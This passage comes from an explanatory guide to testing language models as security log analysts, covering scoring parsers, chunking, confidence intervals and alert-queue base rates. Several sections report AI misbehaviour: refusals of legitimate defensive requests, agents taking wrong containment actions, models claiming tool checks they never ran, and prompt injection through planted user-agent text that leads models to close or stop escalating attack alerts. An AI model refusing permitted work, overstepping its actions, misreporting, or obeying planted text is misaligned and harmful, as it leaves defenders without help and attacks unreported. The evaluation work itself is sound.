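| Threat type | `THREAT_TYPE` | `Threat Type:` | A space is not an underscore, so the parser finds nothing |

The program gave no error message and scored every threat type it failed to read as wrong. The tolerant parser also accepted spaces and hyphens in field names. Severity accuracy was 58% with both parsers, as expected if the only fault was in reading the threat type.

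The underscore explains the 0%, but the 76% also depends on the tolerant parser translating the model's wording into broader categories, so that "SQL injection – union" counts as "SQL injection". A third parser that accepted the new field names but left the values unchanged would have separated the two effects.

Translation brings the opposite risk, that the parser credits wrong answers. Garware and Zisad's parser looks for the correct category's keyword in the predicted text. If the correct category is SQL injection, a reply such as "Threat Type: path traversal, not SQL injection" contains the keyword and might get credit. They acknowledge not measuring how often this happens. A tester can estimate the rate by reading a random sample of credited replies. If she reads 100 and finds no false credit, the true rate is probably below 3%.

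The 12 remaining errors are also suspicious. They make up every case in three categories (reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing), while every case in the other ten categories counts as correct. Garware and Zisad attribute this to the three kinds of attack looking alike in a log. But a fault in the translation rules could produce the same pattern, and some replies in these categories just repeated the prompt. Garware and Zisad's proposed standard requires testers to separate wrong answers, empty answers and parsing failures in any category with low accuracy, but they don't do so for these three.

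Fifty cases are enough to show the parser's effect, because both parsers read the same replies, but too few to measure the model precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 76% runs from about 63% to 86%. Only one of the 50 cases is benign, so the test gives almost no information about false alarms.

The earlier version of the model had scored 68% with what Garware and Zisad describe as the same strict parser. They got 0% only after retraining the model with the same settings. Either the retrained model formats its replies differently or the new parser isn't an exact copy of the old one. Either way, testers should recheck the parser whenever they change the model.

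### Unreadable answers, refusals and timeouts

Sometimes the model gives no usable answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a student cyber defence competition, using three models from 2024. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. The rate was 18.9% for incident response and 43.8% for securing systems, but zero for log analysis. Refusals may therefore be rare in a test where the model only has to decide whether a log contains an attack, but common if it also has to say how to respond to the attack.

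Campbell and colleagues found a refusal rate of 21.8% for requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% for those that didn't. When they removed the mention from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%. A tester who adds "this is an authorised security test" to her prompt may therefore get more missing answers. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases and also counted vague advice as refusal, so their rates depend on a parser too.

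The security company Elastic, in an account of how it compares models for its own product, counts errors and timeouts as reliability failures and leaves them out of the quality average. This prevents a crash from looking like a bad judgement, but it flatters a model that fails mostly on the hardest cases. Take these invented results from another run of the 1,000 shop windows:

| | Model answers "attack" | Model answers "benign" | No usable answer | Total |
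|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label is "attack" | 34 | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| Label is "benign" | 80 | 840 | 30 | 950 |

Answers are missing for 16% of the attack windows but only 3% of the benign ones, perhaps because the attacks produce long requests that take more time to process. The score depends on how the tester treats the 38 missing answers:

| Treatment of missing answers | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
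|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Assume all are wrong | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Assume all are right | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Count all as "attack" | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Count all as "benign" | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

A working system might send unanswered cases to an analyst or drop them, and the last two rows correspond to these options. These rows describe the whole system rather than the model's ability to recognise attacks.

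A tester can handle missing answers like this:

1. Save every reply in full before any program reads it, and note why it ended (finished, length limit, timeout or service error).
2. Put each case in exactly one group: "attack", "benign", "uncertain" if the prompt allows it, unreadable, refused, or no reply. Check that the groups add up to the number of cases sent.
3. Decide on retries in advance. Retry only when the service fails, allow every model the same number of attempts, and report how often the first attempt failed.
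4. Have a person who can't see the labels read a random sample from every group, including replies that the parser read without trouble.
5. If the parser misread any of them, correct it and rescore the saved replies of all the models.
6. Publish the size of each group, then the scores with all missing answers counted as wrong and with all counted as right.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample and using the same scoring criteria for every model. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. For AuditBench, Anand and colleagues wrote a second parser for replies in broken JSON (a standard format for structured data) and checked by hand that their program scored replies correctly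 for all models and scenarios.

A parser can't score free-text explanations, so Anand and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the explanations for correct detections from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.8 for judging alerts to 4.6 for lateral movement. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations. Their agreement with each other was only 0.41 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, and Gemini's agreement with their consensus was 0.58. The ratings are therefore a rough guide to quality, too imprecise to separate models a few tenths of a point apart.

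### Splitting a long log into chunks

When a log is too long for one prompt, the tester has to split it and combine the model's answers. AuditBench's rule for judging alerts counts an attack as detected if the model flags even one chunk. Under this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected all five OpTC attacks, but it also flagged 116 of the 145 benign chunks (80%).

The comparison with random flagging, made earlier for Gemini 2.5 Flash, rests on a short calculation. Suppose a program flags each chunk at random with probability *p*. The chance that it leaves a given chunk unflagged is 1 − *p*. If its choices are independent, the chance that it leaves all *k* chunks of a log unflagged is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that it flags at least one is:

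```
P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.8, k = 4:   1 − 0.2^4 = 1 − 0.0016 = 0.9984
```

The five OpTC attack logs fill 3, 5, 5, 6 and 7 chunks, so flagging each chunk at random with 80% probability would detect all five logs 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect recall is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is equally weak.

A low flagging rate doesn't solve the problem if the logs are long enough:

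| Share of chunks flagged at random | Log of 1 chunk | Log of 4 chunks | Log of 20 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 28% | 81% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

A real model's answers are not fully independent, because chunks from the same log resemble each other. Flags therefore usually cluster in some logs, which lowers the chance that a given log gets at least one, so the formula is only a rough comparison.

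The counting rule also affects the number of false positives. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on the OpTC alerts is 0.08, with 5 true positives and 116 false positives. If the tester counted whole logs for both true and false positives, and each of the ten benign logs had at least one flagged chunk, there would be 10 false positives and F1 would be 0.50, even though the model had flagged every log.

Changing the chunk size has a similar effect. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the lab alerts, with F1 calculated from the published counts:

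| Lines per chunk | Attacks detected | Benign chunks flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 of 5 | 26 of 39 (67%) | 0.28 |
| 400 | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0.36 |
| 800 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 11 (91%) | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 0.59 |

As chunks get larger, F1 doubles even though the model gets worse at telling attack chunks from benign ones, because there are fewer benign chunks to misclassify. At 1,600 lines per chunk, the model flags every chunk and gets its highest F1. Anand and colleagues describe performance as fairly stable across chunk sizes, which is true of the number of attacks detected but not of F1 on this task.

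The tester should combine chunk answers the way the working system would, and do the same for attack and benign logs. She can also count a detection only when a flagged chunk contains part of the labelled attack. If the attack fits into one chunk, a model that flags each chunk at random with probability *p* then succeeds with probability *p*, however long the log is. Overlapping the chunks makes it less likely that a boundary will split an attack. If she publishes the answer for every chunk, readers can recalculate the scores under another rule.

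### What changed the scores in AuditBench

Anand and colleagues also varied the prompt, the format of the logs and the size of the model. Their first prompt defined the task and asked for an explanation. The second added a security expert's persona, more precise definitions, examples and common false alarms to ignore, and asked the model to weigh the evidence before rating its suspicion as low, medium or high. Only "high" counted as a detection. These are the F1 scores for two of the four tasks, with the lab and OpTC data combined:

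| Model | Judging alerts: first prompt | Judging alerts: second prompt | Data theft: first prompt | Data theft: second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

On data theft, the second prompt improved every model's results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to last. On alerts, it helped Llama and hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers revised the prompts after looking at false positives from two lab scenarios per task, and the results include those scenarios, so part of the gain may not carry over to new logs.

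Results also depend on which ratings count as detections. When Anand and colleagues also counted "medium" ratings on the alert task, Llama detected no additional attacks and its false positive rate rose by 66 percentage points. The change made results worse for most models, but it improved GPT-5's F1 on raw logs in all four tasks.

The log format also had mixed effects. Anand and colleagues used the program SPADE to convert raw system logs into a list of actions, such as a process reading a file, which reduced one lab log from 1.2 million lines to 5,198. Llama did better with the converted logs in all four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the raw logs in three tasks and equally well with both formats in the fourth. For persistence, its F1 was 1.00 with raw logs and 0.47 with converted ones. The comparison covers only scenarios with usable raw logs, which left a single attack for lateral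 movement. Each chunk held 1,000 raw lines or 400 converted ones, so in the alert task, changing the format also changed the number of chunks.

The format also influenced which mistakes the models made. Across the scenarios available in both formats, the five models made 75 distinct false accusations, and only one of these occurred in both formats.

To compare sizes, Anand and colleagues took the best score among three smaller models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) and the best of two larger ones (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), all with converted logs:

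| Task | Lab: best smaller model | Lab: best larger model | OpTC: best smaller model | OpTC: best larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alerts | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lateral movement | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Persistence | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Data theft | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller models win four of the eight comparisons and tie two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of three has an advantage over the best of two, and most scores are based on five or fewer attacks. Still, it suggests that a buyer should try the cheaper model before assuming the larger one is better.

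Reversals like Gemini 2.5 Pro's on data theft support Anand and colleagues' caution about ranking models with AuditBench. They recommend using it instead to study how a particular design decision affects a particular model. All five models are from 2025, so the individual scores are dated.

### Adding a workflow around the model

The system around the model can matter as much as the prompt. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* reported that four models identified no malicious activity on their own but averaged 93% inside a structured workflow. The underlying paper is *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), from the University of Oslo and Norway's defence research establishment.

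The experiment used two 30-minute windows from the same web server, one during an attack that included password guessing and one when no attack was recorded. The alert text was only "Suspicious behaviour". In the baseline, the model received the alert and an overview of the network detector's records, such as alert counts and the busiest addresses. In the workflow, the model first chose database queries and search terms, which a program then ran. In a second call, the model summarised the results, and in a third it gave a verdict or requested one more round. Each model judged each window 100 times in both the baseline and the workflow. The cells give the number of "malicious", "benign" and "uncertain" verdicts, in that order.

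| Model | Attack, baseline | Attack, workflow | No attack, baseline | No attack, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

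Eilertsen and colleagues write that the baseline models classified the attack as benign, but in their table 264 of the 400 baseline verdicts on the attack were "uncertain". If uncertain cases go to an analyst, 66% of the baseline runs would have been reviewed rather than none. The workflow's false negative rate also depends on how "uncertain" is counted. They report a highest rate of 4%, but Gemma failed to call the attack malicious in 19% of its workflow runs.

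The workflow changed both the procedure and the evidence. The baseline model was never given the search results, which in one run included 286 failed logins for a single user. Help Net Security nevertheless says that the models had the same data and attributes the improvement almost entirely to structure. A third arrangement, in which the model gets all the search results in one prompt, would show how much the procedure adds.

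The workflow's instructions also listed repeated login failures as something to look for, and the attack included password guessing. The experiment covered only one attack, so it can't show how well the same instructions would work on others.

### What to fix and what to record

Elastic keeps the agent, tools, data and prompts the same and changes only the model. This shows which model works best in that one system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that finding out what each model is capable of may require a different prompt for each. The tester should then give every model the same amount of tuning on separate practice cases, and record each change with its reason and effect.

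| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Full version name and date of the run; for open models, also the file version and the degree of compression |
| Prompt | The exact text, including system instructions, worked examples and output format |
| Tools | Which tools were available, their versions, every call with its results, and any limit on the number of calls |
| Sampling | Temperature, reasoning setting, and any seed |
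| Input length | Chunk size, overlap, and how many cases lost text |
| Output length | The limit, and how many replies reached it |
| Scoring | Parser version, cut-off for a detection, and treatment of missing and uncertain answers |
| Repeats | Runs per case, retries, and how often the verdict changed |

A product name isn't enough to identify a model. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published hate speech experiment in which the model was identified only as GPT-4. Two versions of GPT-4 caught 82% and 41% of the hateful posts. Results from open models also vary with compression, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In a game where attackers tried to extract a secret, one copy of CodeLlama revealed it in 70% of attempts at the strongest compression and in 18% without compression. Neither experiment used logs, so the effects could be larger or smaller on a log test.

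Saved tool calls show whether the model did the work it describes. Elastic caps an answer's score at 6 out of 10 if the model skipped a required tool call, because a model may report the result of a file check it never ran. The tester also has to reset the environment between runs. Elastic removes the chat channels its agents create but keeps the cases they open. If a later agent can search those cases, it may find an earlier model's verdict.

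Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Anand and colleagues set it to 0 where they could, but GPT-5 allowed only the default of 1. Commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at 0, so the tester should run at least a sample of cases several times.

Repeated runs don't replace additional cases. The 100 runs per model in the Oslo experiment measure how consistently a model judges one attack, not how many attacks it would recognise. If a tester runs *n* cases *r* times each, and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same case, the results carry about as much information as this number of independent cases:

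```
effective number of cases = n r / (1 + (r − 1) ρ)

n = 50, r = 10, ρ = 0.8:   500 / 8.2 = 61
```

Running each of the shop's 50 attack windows ten times would thus produce 500 answers but only about as much information as running 61 different windows once each. The tester should average the runs for each window first and then calculate the confidence interval across windows. If she instead takes a majority vote of the ten answers, she is testing a different system that costs ten times as much to run.

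## Reporting recognition, escalation and resistance separately

After the runs, the tester knows the model's verdict on each window of the shop's logs, whether the system escalated that window to a human, and whether text she planted in the user agent field changed either outcome. If she averages these results into one score, a system that misses attacks can score the same as one that recognizes them but stops reporting them when an attacker's planted text tells it to.

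### The rates and their denominators

| Rate | Cases counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition (recall) | Attacks that the model calls attacks | All attacks, clean version |
| False positive rate | Benign cases that the model calls attacks | All benign cases, clean version |
| Escalation given recognition | Recognised attacks that the system escalates | Recognised attacks |
| Escalation of attacks | Attacks that the system escalates | All attacks, clean version |
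| Escalation of benign cases | Benign cases that the system escalates | All benign cases, clean version |
| Resistance | Attacks that the system escalates both with and without the payload | Attacks that it escalates without the payload |

The table has two escalation rates for attacks because some systems escalate attacks they have not recognised, for instance by sending every "uncertain" verdict to an analyst. The tester can also calculate resistance for verdicts instead of escalations, or for benign cases the system correctly did not escalate, as long as she states which.

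She can't calculate resistance from totals. In the shop's matched test, which compared clean, harmless and injected versions of each window, the model called 40 of the 50 attack windows "attack" when they were clean and 16 when they contained the payload. Dividing 16 by 40 gives 40%. But suppose the individual answers were these:

| | With payload: "attack" | With payload: "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
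| Clean: "attack" | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Clean: "benign" | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The model's verdicts have a resistance of 14/40, or 35%. The model got the two windows in the second row wrong when they were clean, so they are not evidence of resistance.

The payload may not have caused all 26 losses, because models sometimes change their answers between runs. Some of the 40 correct answers were probably lucky and would not recur on a second clean run. The harmless version of each window provides an estimate of how many losses would occur without the payload. If the model still answers "attack" for 38 of the 40 windows with harmless text, about two losses are due to ordinary instability and about 24 to the payload's content.

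The problem also occurred in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulated a large company's network and let language models close alerts they judged harmless. In one injection test, Google's Gemini 4 closed the alert for one of eight selected attacks when Canale scored it again without any planted text.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how much the denominator matters. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed 19 of 46 attack cases before any text was planted. An attacking program that rewrote its planted text after seeing each verdict then got the model to close 56% of the other 27 cases (about 15) within eight attempts, so resistance was about 44%. Dividing all 34 closures by all 46 cases would give an attack success rate of 74%, but the model had closed 19 of those cases without any planted text.

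### Two systems and a misleading average

Suppose two systems judge the same 100 attacks and 1,000 benign cases. A third program, System C, simply escalates everything.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Recognised attacks escalated | 90 of 95 (95%) | 55 of 60 (92%) | 100 of 100 |
| Escalated attacks that survive injection | 45 of 90 (50%) | 54 of 55 (98%) | 100 of 100 |
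| Attacks escalated, average of clean and injected runs | 67.5% | 54.5% | 100% |
| Benign cases escalated | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 of 1,000 |

A and B each escalate an attack with a payload only if they also escalate it without one. A has the higher average, at (90 + 45) / 200 against (55 + 54) / 200, but when every attack carries a payload, B escalates 54 attacks and A only 45.

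The average assumes that half of all attackers plant text. If the true share is *q*, A escalates 90 − 45*q* of every 100 attacks and B escalates 55 − *q*. A therefore escalates more attacks than B unless about 80% or more (*q* ≥ 35/44) carry a payload like the tester's. The tester can't know *q*, and it would probably rise if attackers learned that a sentence in the user agent halves their chance of being reported. It is better to publish both figures and let readers choose the weights.

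The resistance rates of 50% and 98% are also measured on different attacks, because each system is tested only on the attacks it escalated without the payload. Suppose A escalates all 55 of the attacks that B does, plus 35 that are harder to spot. With the payload, A still escalates 38 of the shared 55 and 7 of the other 35. Its resistance on the shared attacks is therefore 38 / 55, or 69%. B is still more resistant, but by 29 percentage points instead of 48.

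System C is useless because it flags every case. It still scores perfectly on attacks, with or without payloads, so readers can't distinguish it from a good system unless the report includes the results for benign cases.

### Escalation and the analysts' workload

The opposite mistake is to praise a system for escalating very little. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them caused by the attack. For each alert, the model could search the surrounding logs before dismissing or escalating it. The researchers compared five ways of organising the investigation and reported "investigation load", the share of all alerts that the system escalates.

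The method with the lowest load, 8.5%, ran three separate investigations and took a majority vote. It dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts. The attack produced 18% of all alerts, so any system that escalates only 8.5% of all alerts must miss at least 53% of the attack alerts. Such a low load therefore indicated failure. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a system dismissing every alert would have a load of zero.

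The share of dismissed alerts that are benign can overstate a system's performance just as much. The best of the five methods missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, yet about 92% of its dismissals were correct, as calculated from the published rates. In a queue where 0.01% of alerts are attacks, more than 99.99% of dismissals by a system with the same miss rate would be correct.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent challenges another's proposed verdict and a third decides. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18% that a perfect system would escalate. They designed it after studying the other methods' failures on the same alerts, so it may perform worse on new ones.

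The sample's attack and benign alerts are also easy to separate. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A program that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have an F1 of 0.99, against AIDA's 0.958. A model without labelled examples couldn't know which rules to pick, but publishing the program's score beside the models' would show readers how easy the test is for a system that knew.

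Escalation results also depend on whether alerts or attacks are counted. One attack can set off several alerts, and closing one does little harm if another reaches an analyst. Canale therefore counts the attack alerts that a model closes separately from the attacks left with no alert. In one experiment, flash-lite closed 31 of 59 attack alerts (53%), which left 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%) with no alert in the queue.

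Counting closed alerts can give a very different result from counting lost attacks. Canale's recommended pipeline, which ends with Gemini 4, found 127 of 209 attacks across three simulated networks. Gemini closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, so none of the 127 was lost. Fixed rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of Gemini's answer, so the result depended on its decisions for only the other 25. A report should give both the rate for the whole system and the rate for the cases the model decides.

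### The measures in OpenSec

*OpenSec*, from January 2026, tests models on simulated incidents and shows how these denominators work in practice. This table gives Barnes's results for 40 episodes per model. A containment is any action that isolates a machine, blocks a domain or resets an account. The fourth column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containments as a share of episodes with any | Containments preceded by trusted evidence | Episodes with a contextual injection violation |
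|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 (65%) | 70% | 54.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 (57.5%) | 77% | 42.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 (45%) | 72% | 39.2% | 20% |

Barnes's "false positive rate" is the percentage in the third column. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate mostly because it acted less often, though Barnes treats the rate as a sign of restraint. Sonnet took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and 72% of the 25 episodes in which it did act included a wrong action, about the same as for DeepSeek. According to *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), Barnes's expanded account of the results, the attacker reached the data theft stage in all 15 episodes in which Sonnet took no containment action.

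GPT-5.2 made at least one wrong containment in 82.5% of its episodes, but it averaged 0.43 wrong containments for each correct one. If that ratio held throughout, about 30% of its containments were wrong. An operations manager who has to restore wrongly isolated machines needs the number of wrong containments, while someone deciding whether to let the agent handle a whole incident unsupervised needs the episode rate.

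Every episode contains a real attack, so OpenSec can't measure how often an agent would isolate machines when there is no attack. The expanded account opens with the claim that models acted in 45 to 97.5% of the episodes "they should have left alone", but there were no such episodes.

The evidence rate is calculated over actions, and a containment counts as evidence-gated if the model had already fetched trusted evidence about that target. Isolating the right machine on a hunch lowers an agent's score, which is sensible because the next hunch may be wrong. But fetching evidence first doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the expanded results, which cover eight models up to February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest evidence rate, 72.2%, but still took a wrong action in 92.5% of episodes.

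The last column counts episodes in which a tool call used something that appeared only in planted text written to fit the incident. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in the expanded results, at 45%.

This definition can produce both false positives and false negatives. The tools include log searches, so an agent that looks up a planted domain to check it may count as compromised. An agent that does nothing because it believes a planted message saying there is no threat isn't counted, since it makes no tool call. The test lacks a clean version of each scenario. OpenSec can replay the attacker's moves from a saved record, so it should be fairly easy to add these versions, along with episodes that contain no attack.

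Barnes also combines several results into one reward. The reward adds a point for each correct containment and subtracts half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap, with no penalty for failing to contain the attack. DeepSeek has the highest reward, 3.45, and Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest, 2.37, even though it took the fewest wrong actions. The separate rates support Barnes's warning that the reward alone is not a sufficient basis for deployment.

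### Confidence intervals

Forty episodes leave a lot of room for chance. A Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the observed one. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, it is:

```
centre      =  (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width  =  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)

z = 1.96 for a 95% interval
```

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), can give limits below 0% or above 100%, and its interval has zero width when *p* is 0 or 1. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It runs from 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2's 33 wrong episodes out of 40, and from 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5's 18 out of 40. On contextual injections, it runs from 14% to 40% for GPT-5.2's 10 violations in 40 episodes, and from 7% to 29% for DeepSeek's 6 in 40. The injection intervals overlap so much that the order of the models could easily change in another test.

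A test with zero failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, direct overrides suppressed none of 120 malicious records in the classification task. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in 120 independent cases is (1 − *r*)¹²⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 2.5%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper limit. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 3%.) For *n* cases without a failure, the one-sided limit is roughly 3 / *n*, so showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cases.

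The upper limit on the true loss rate is much higher for small samples. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks it decided in Canale's recommended pipeline, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%. An attacker who revised the planted text after each verdict removed none of the seven targeted attacks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 35%. But when Canale ran the same pipeline on three new simulated networks, the model lost four attacks.

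### Comparing systems on the same cases

Two separate intervals are a poor way to compare systems that judged the same cases. In the example above, System A escalated 45 of the 100 attacks under injection and System B escalated 54, but whether that lead is meaningful depends on how often they disagreed. Suppose both escalated the same 38 attacks. Then A alone escalated 7 and B alone escalated 16.

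McNemar's exact test uses only these 23 disagreements. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 16 would be about 9%, so B's lead under injection could be luck. If A alone had escalated 1 attack and B alone 10, the totals would still be 45 and 54, but the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 1%. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a report gives only the totals.

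Totals are sometimes enough to show that two models differ. If GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 faced the same 40 OpenSec scenarios once each, and GPT-5.2 took a wrong action in 33 and Sonnet in 18, both must have done so in at least 33 + 18 − 40 = 11. That leaves at most 22 scenarios where only GPT-5.2 took a wrong action and 7 where only Sonnet did. If the models were equally prone to wrong actions, a gap as large as even this split, the least favourable to Sonnet, would occur less than 1% of the time. The difference in how many episodes included a wrong action is therefore probably real, but it doesn't show that Sonnet chooses its targets better when it acts.

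### Cases from the same attack

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but cases from one attack rarely are. The shop's 50 attack windows come from ten scripts that the tester ran five times each, and a model that recognises one run of a script will probably recognise the other four. The earlier formula for repeated runs of one case also works for such groups. If the correlation *ρ* between two windows from the same script is 0.5, the 50 windows carry as much information as about 17 independent ones (50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

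The Wilson interval for the shop model's recall of 80% is 67% to 89% with 50 independent windows, but 56% to 93% with the equivalent of 17.

Large groups of related alerts have a much stronger effect. Tsegai and colleagues use Wilson intervals and McNemar's test, but 126 of their 225 attack alerts come from one search for hidden directories on a web server. With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, those 126 alerts would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The results may be quite precise for this particular attack but give little information about the next one.

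The number of evaluation scenarios in OpenSec is similarly uncertain. Barnes gives it as 20 at the tested difficulty in one sentence and 40 in the next. If each model ran 20 scenarios twice, with a correlation of 0.8 between runs, Sonnet's interval for wrong actions would widen from 31–60% to 27–65%, and the paired comparison with GPT-5.2 would also be weaker.

If the tester has the individual results, she can avoid guessing *ρ* by using a bootstrap:

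1. Draw attacks at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep all the cases and runs that belong to an attack together.
2. Calculate the rate on this new sample, or the difference between two systems.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), agents attempted each of 31 questions three times. The paper similarly resamples whole questions, to avoid treating the 93 attempts as 93 separate questions. Doubling the spending limit for the model DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score by 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9, so the extra money may have made no difference. But the questions cover only two security incidents, and many build on earlier answers. Resampling questions can't show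 how much the scores would vary with a third incident.

A tester with few separate attacks should report the result for each kind alongside the average. Canale's pipeline detected 61% of attacks overall, but it detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types used to tune its detection rules and 14 of 81 (17%) of the types kept out of tuning. The 61% would badly mislead an organisation that mostly faces unfamiliar attacks.

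### From test rates to a working queue

The next step is to work out what a rate means for the people who read the alerts. In AuditBench's lab data, Anand and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected all five cases of lateral movement and raised only 11 false alarms in 19,950 log lines. That is a false positive rate of 0.055%, which looks negligible. But suppose the model reads a million lines containing ten attacks and performs exactly as well:

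```
false alarms  =  (11 / 19,950) × 1,000,000  ≈  550
precision     =  10 / (10 + 550)            ≈  1.8%
```

An analyst would go through about 55 false alarms for each real attack. One of the busy OpTC machines wrote about 400 lines per second, and at that rate it would produce a million lines in about 42 minutes. If those lines contained one attack instead of ten, precision would be about 0.2%.

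For any recall *R*, false positive rate *F* and base rate *b*, the expected precision is:

```
precision  =  R b / ( R b + F (1 − b) )
```

The result depends on rates estimated from few events. With only 11 false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 280 to 990 per million lines, even if the alarms are independent. Five detections out of five are compatible with a true recall of 57%. The false-alarm rate also varied with the number of log lines in each prompt. The model raised 25 false alarms (about 1,250 per million lines) with 200 lines per prompt, and 6 (about 300 per million) with 1,600.

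The lab machines were also unusually quiet. On the OpTC logs, the same model had a similar false positive rate, 30 in 61,121 lines, but found only 7 of 19 lateral movements. At those rates, it would catch about four of the ten attacks in a million lines and raise 490 false alarms, for a precision of 0.7%.

For half of the alarms to be real, a model that catches all ten attacks could raise only ten false alarms in a million lines, a rate of 0.001%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 benign lines with no false alarms, roughly 15 times as many lines as in the lab test.

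The base rate must describe the cases the model receives, which may be very different from the raw log. In one of Canale's experiments, detection software reduced about 422,000 events a day to 85 alerts before any reached the language model. Of the 114 alerts scored in that experiment, 65 (57%) concerned attacks. The rate measured at the large SOC described earlier was only 0.01%, so the precision from such a test wouldn't carry over to that SOC's queue.

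An analyst may also investigate several alerts together. Canale groups all alerts about one person, machine or other entity within 24 hours into a "dossier" and reports the number of dossiers as well as the number of alerts. An analyst might be able to dismiss 550 false alarms in one investigation if they all concern the same backup server, but not if they concern 550 different machines.

Canale's main measure is the share of attacks found before false positives exceed ten a day, a limit based on how much work analysts can do. A set of simple detection rules found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day, and found no attacks within the limit. The measure also depends on the size of the organisation. When Canale increased the simulated company's people and traffic tenfold, one pipeline's recall within the limit fell from 62% to 32%, although the attacks were no harder to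 recognise. A report that uses a daily limit should therefore also state the log volume.

### A results table to reuse

The table below collects the measures for the shop. Its figures are all invented, and the recognition figures match the earlier examples. Each rate appears with its counts so that readers can recalculate it. The brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals that treat windows as independent. The wider interval for grouped attacks is on its own line.

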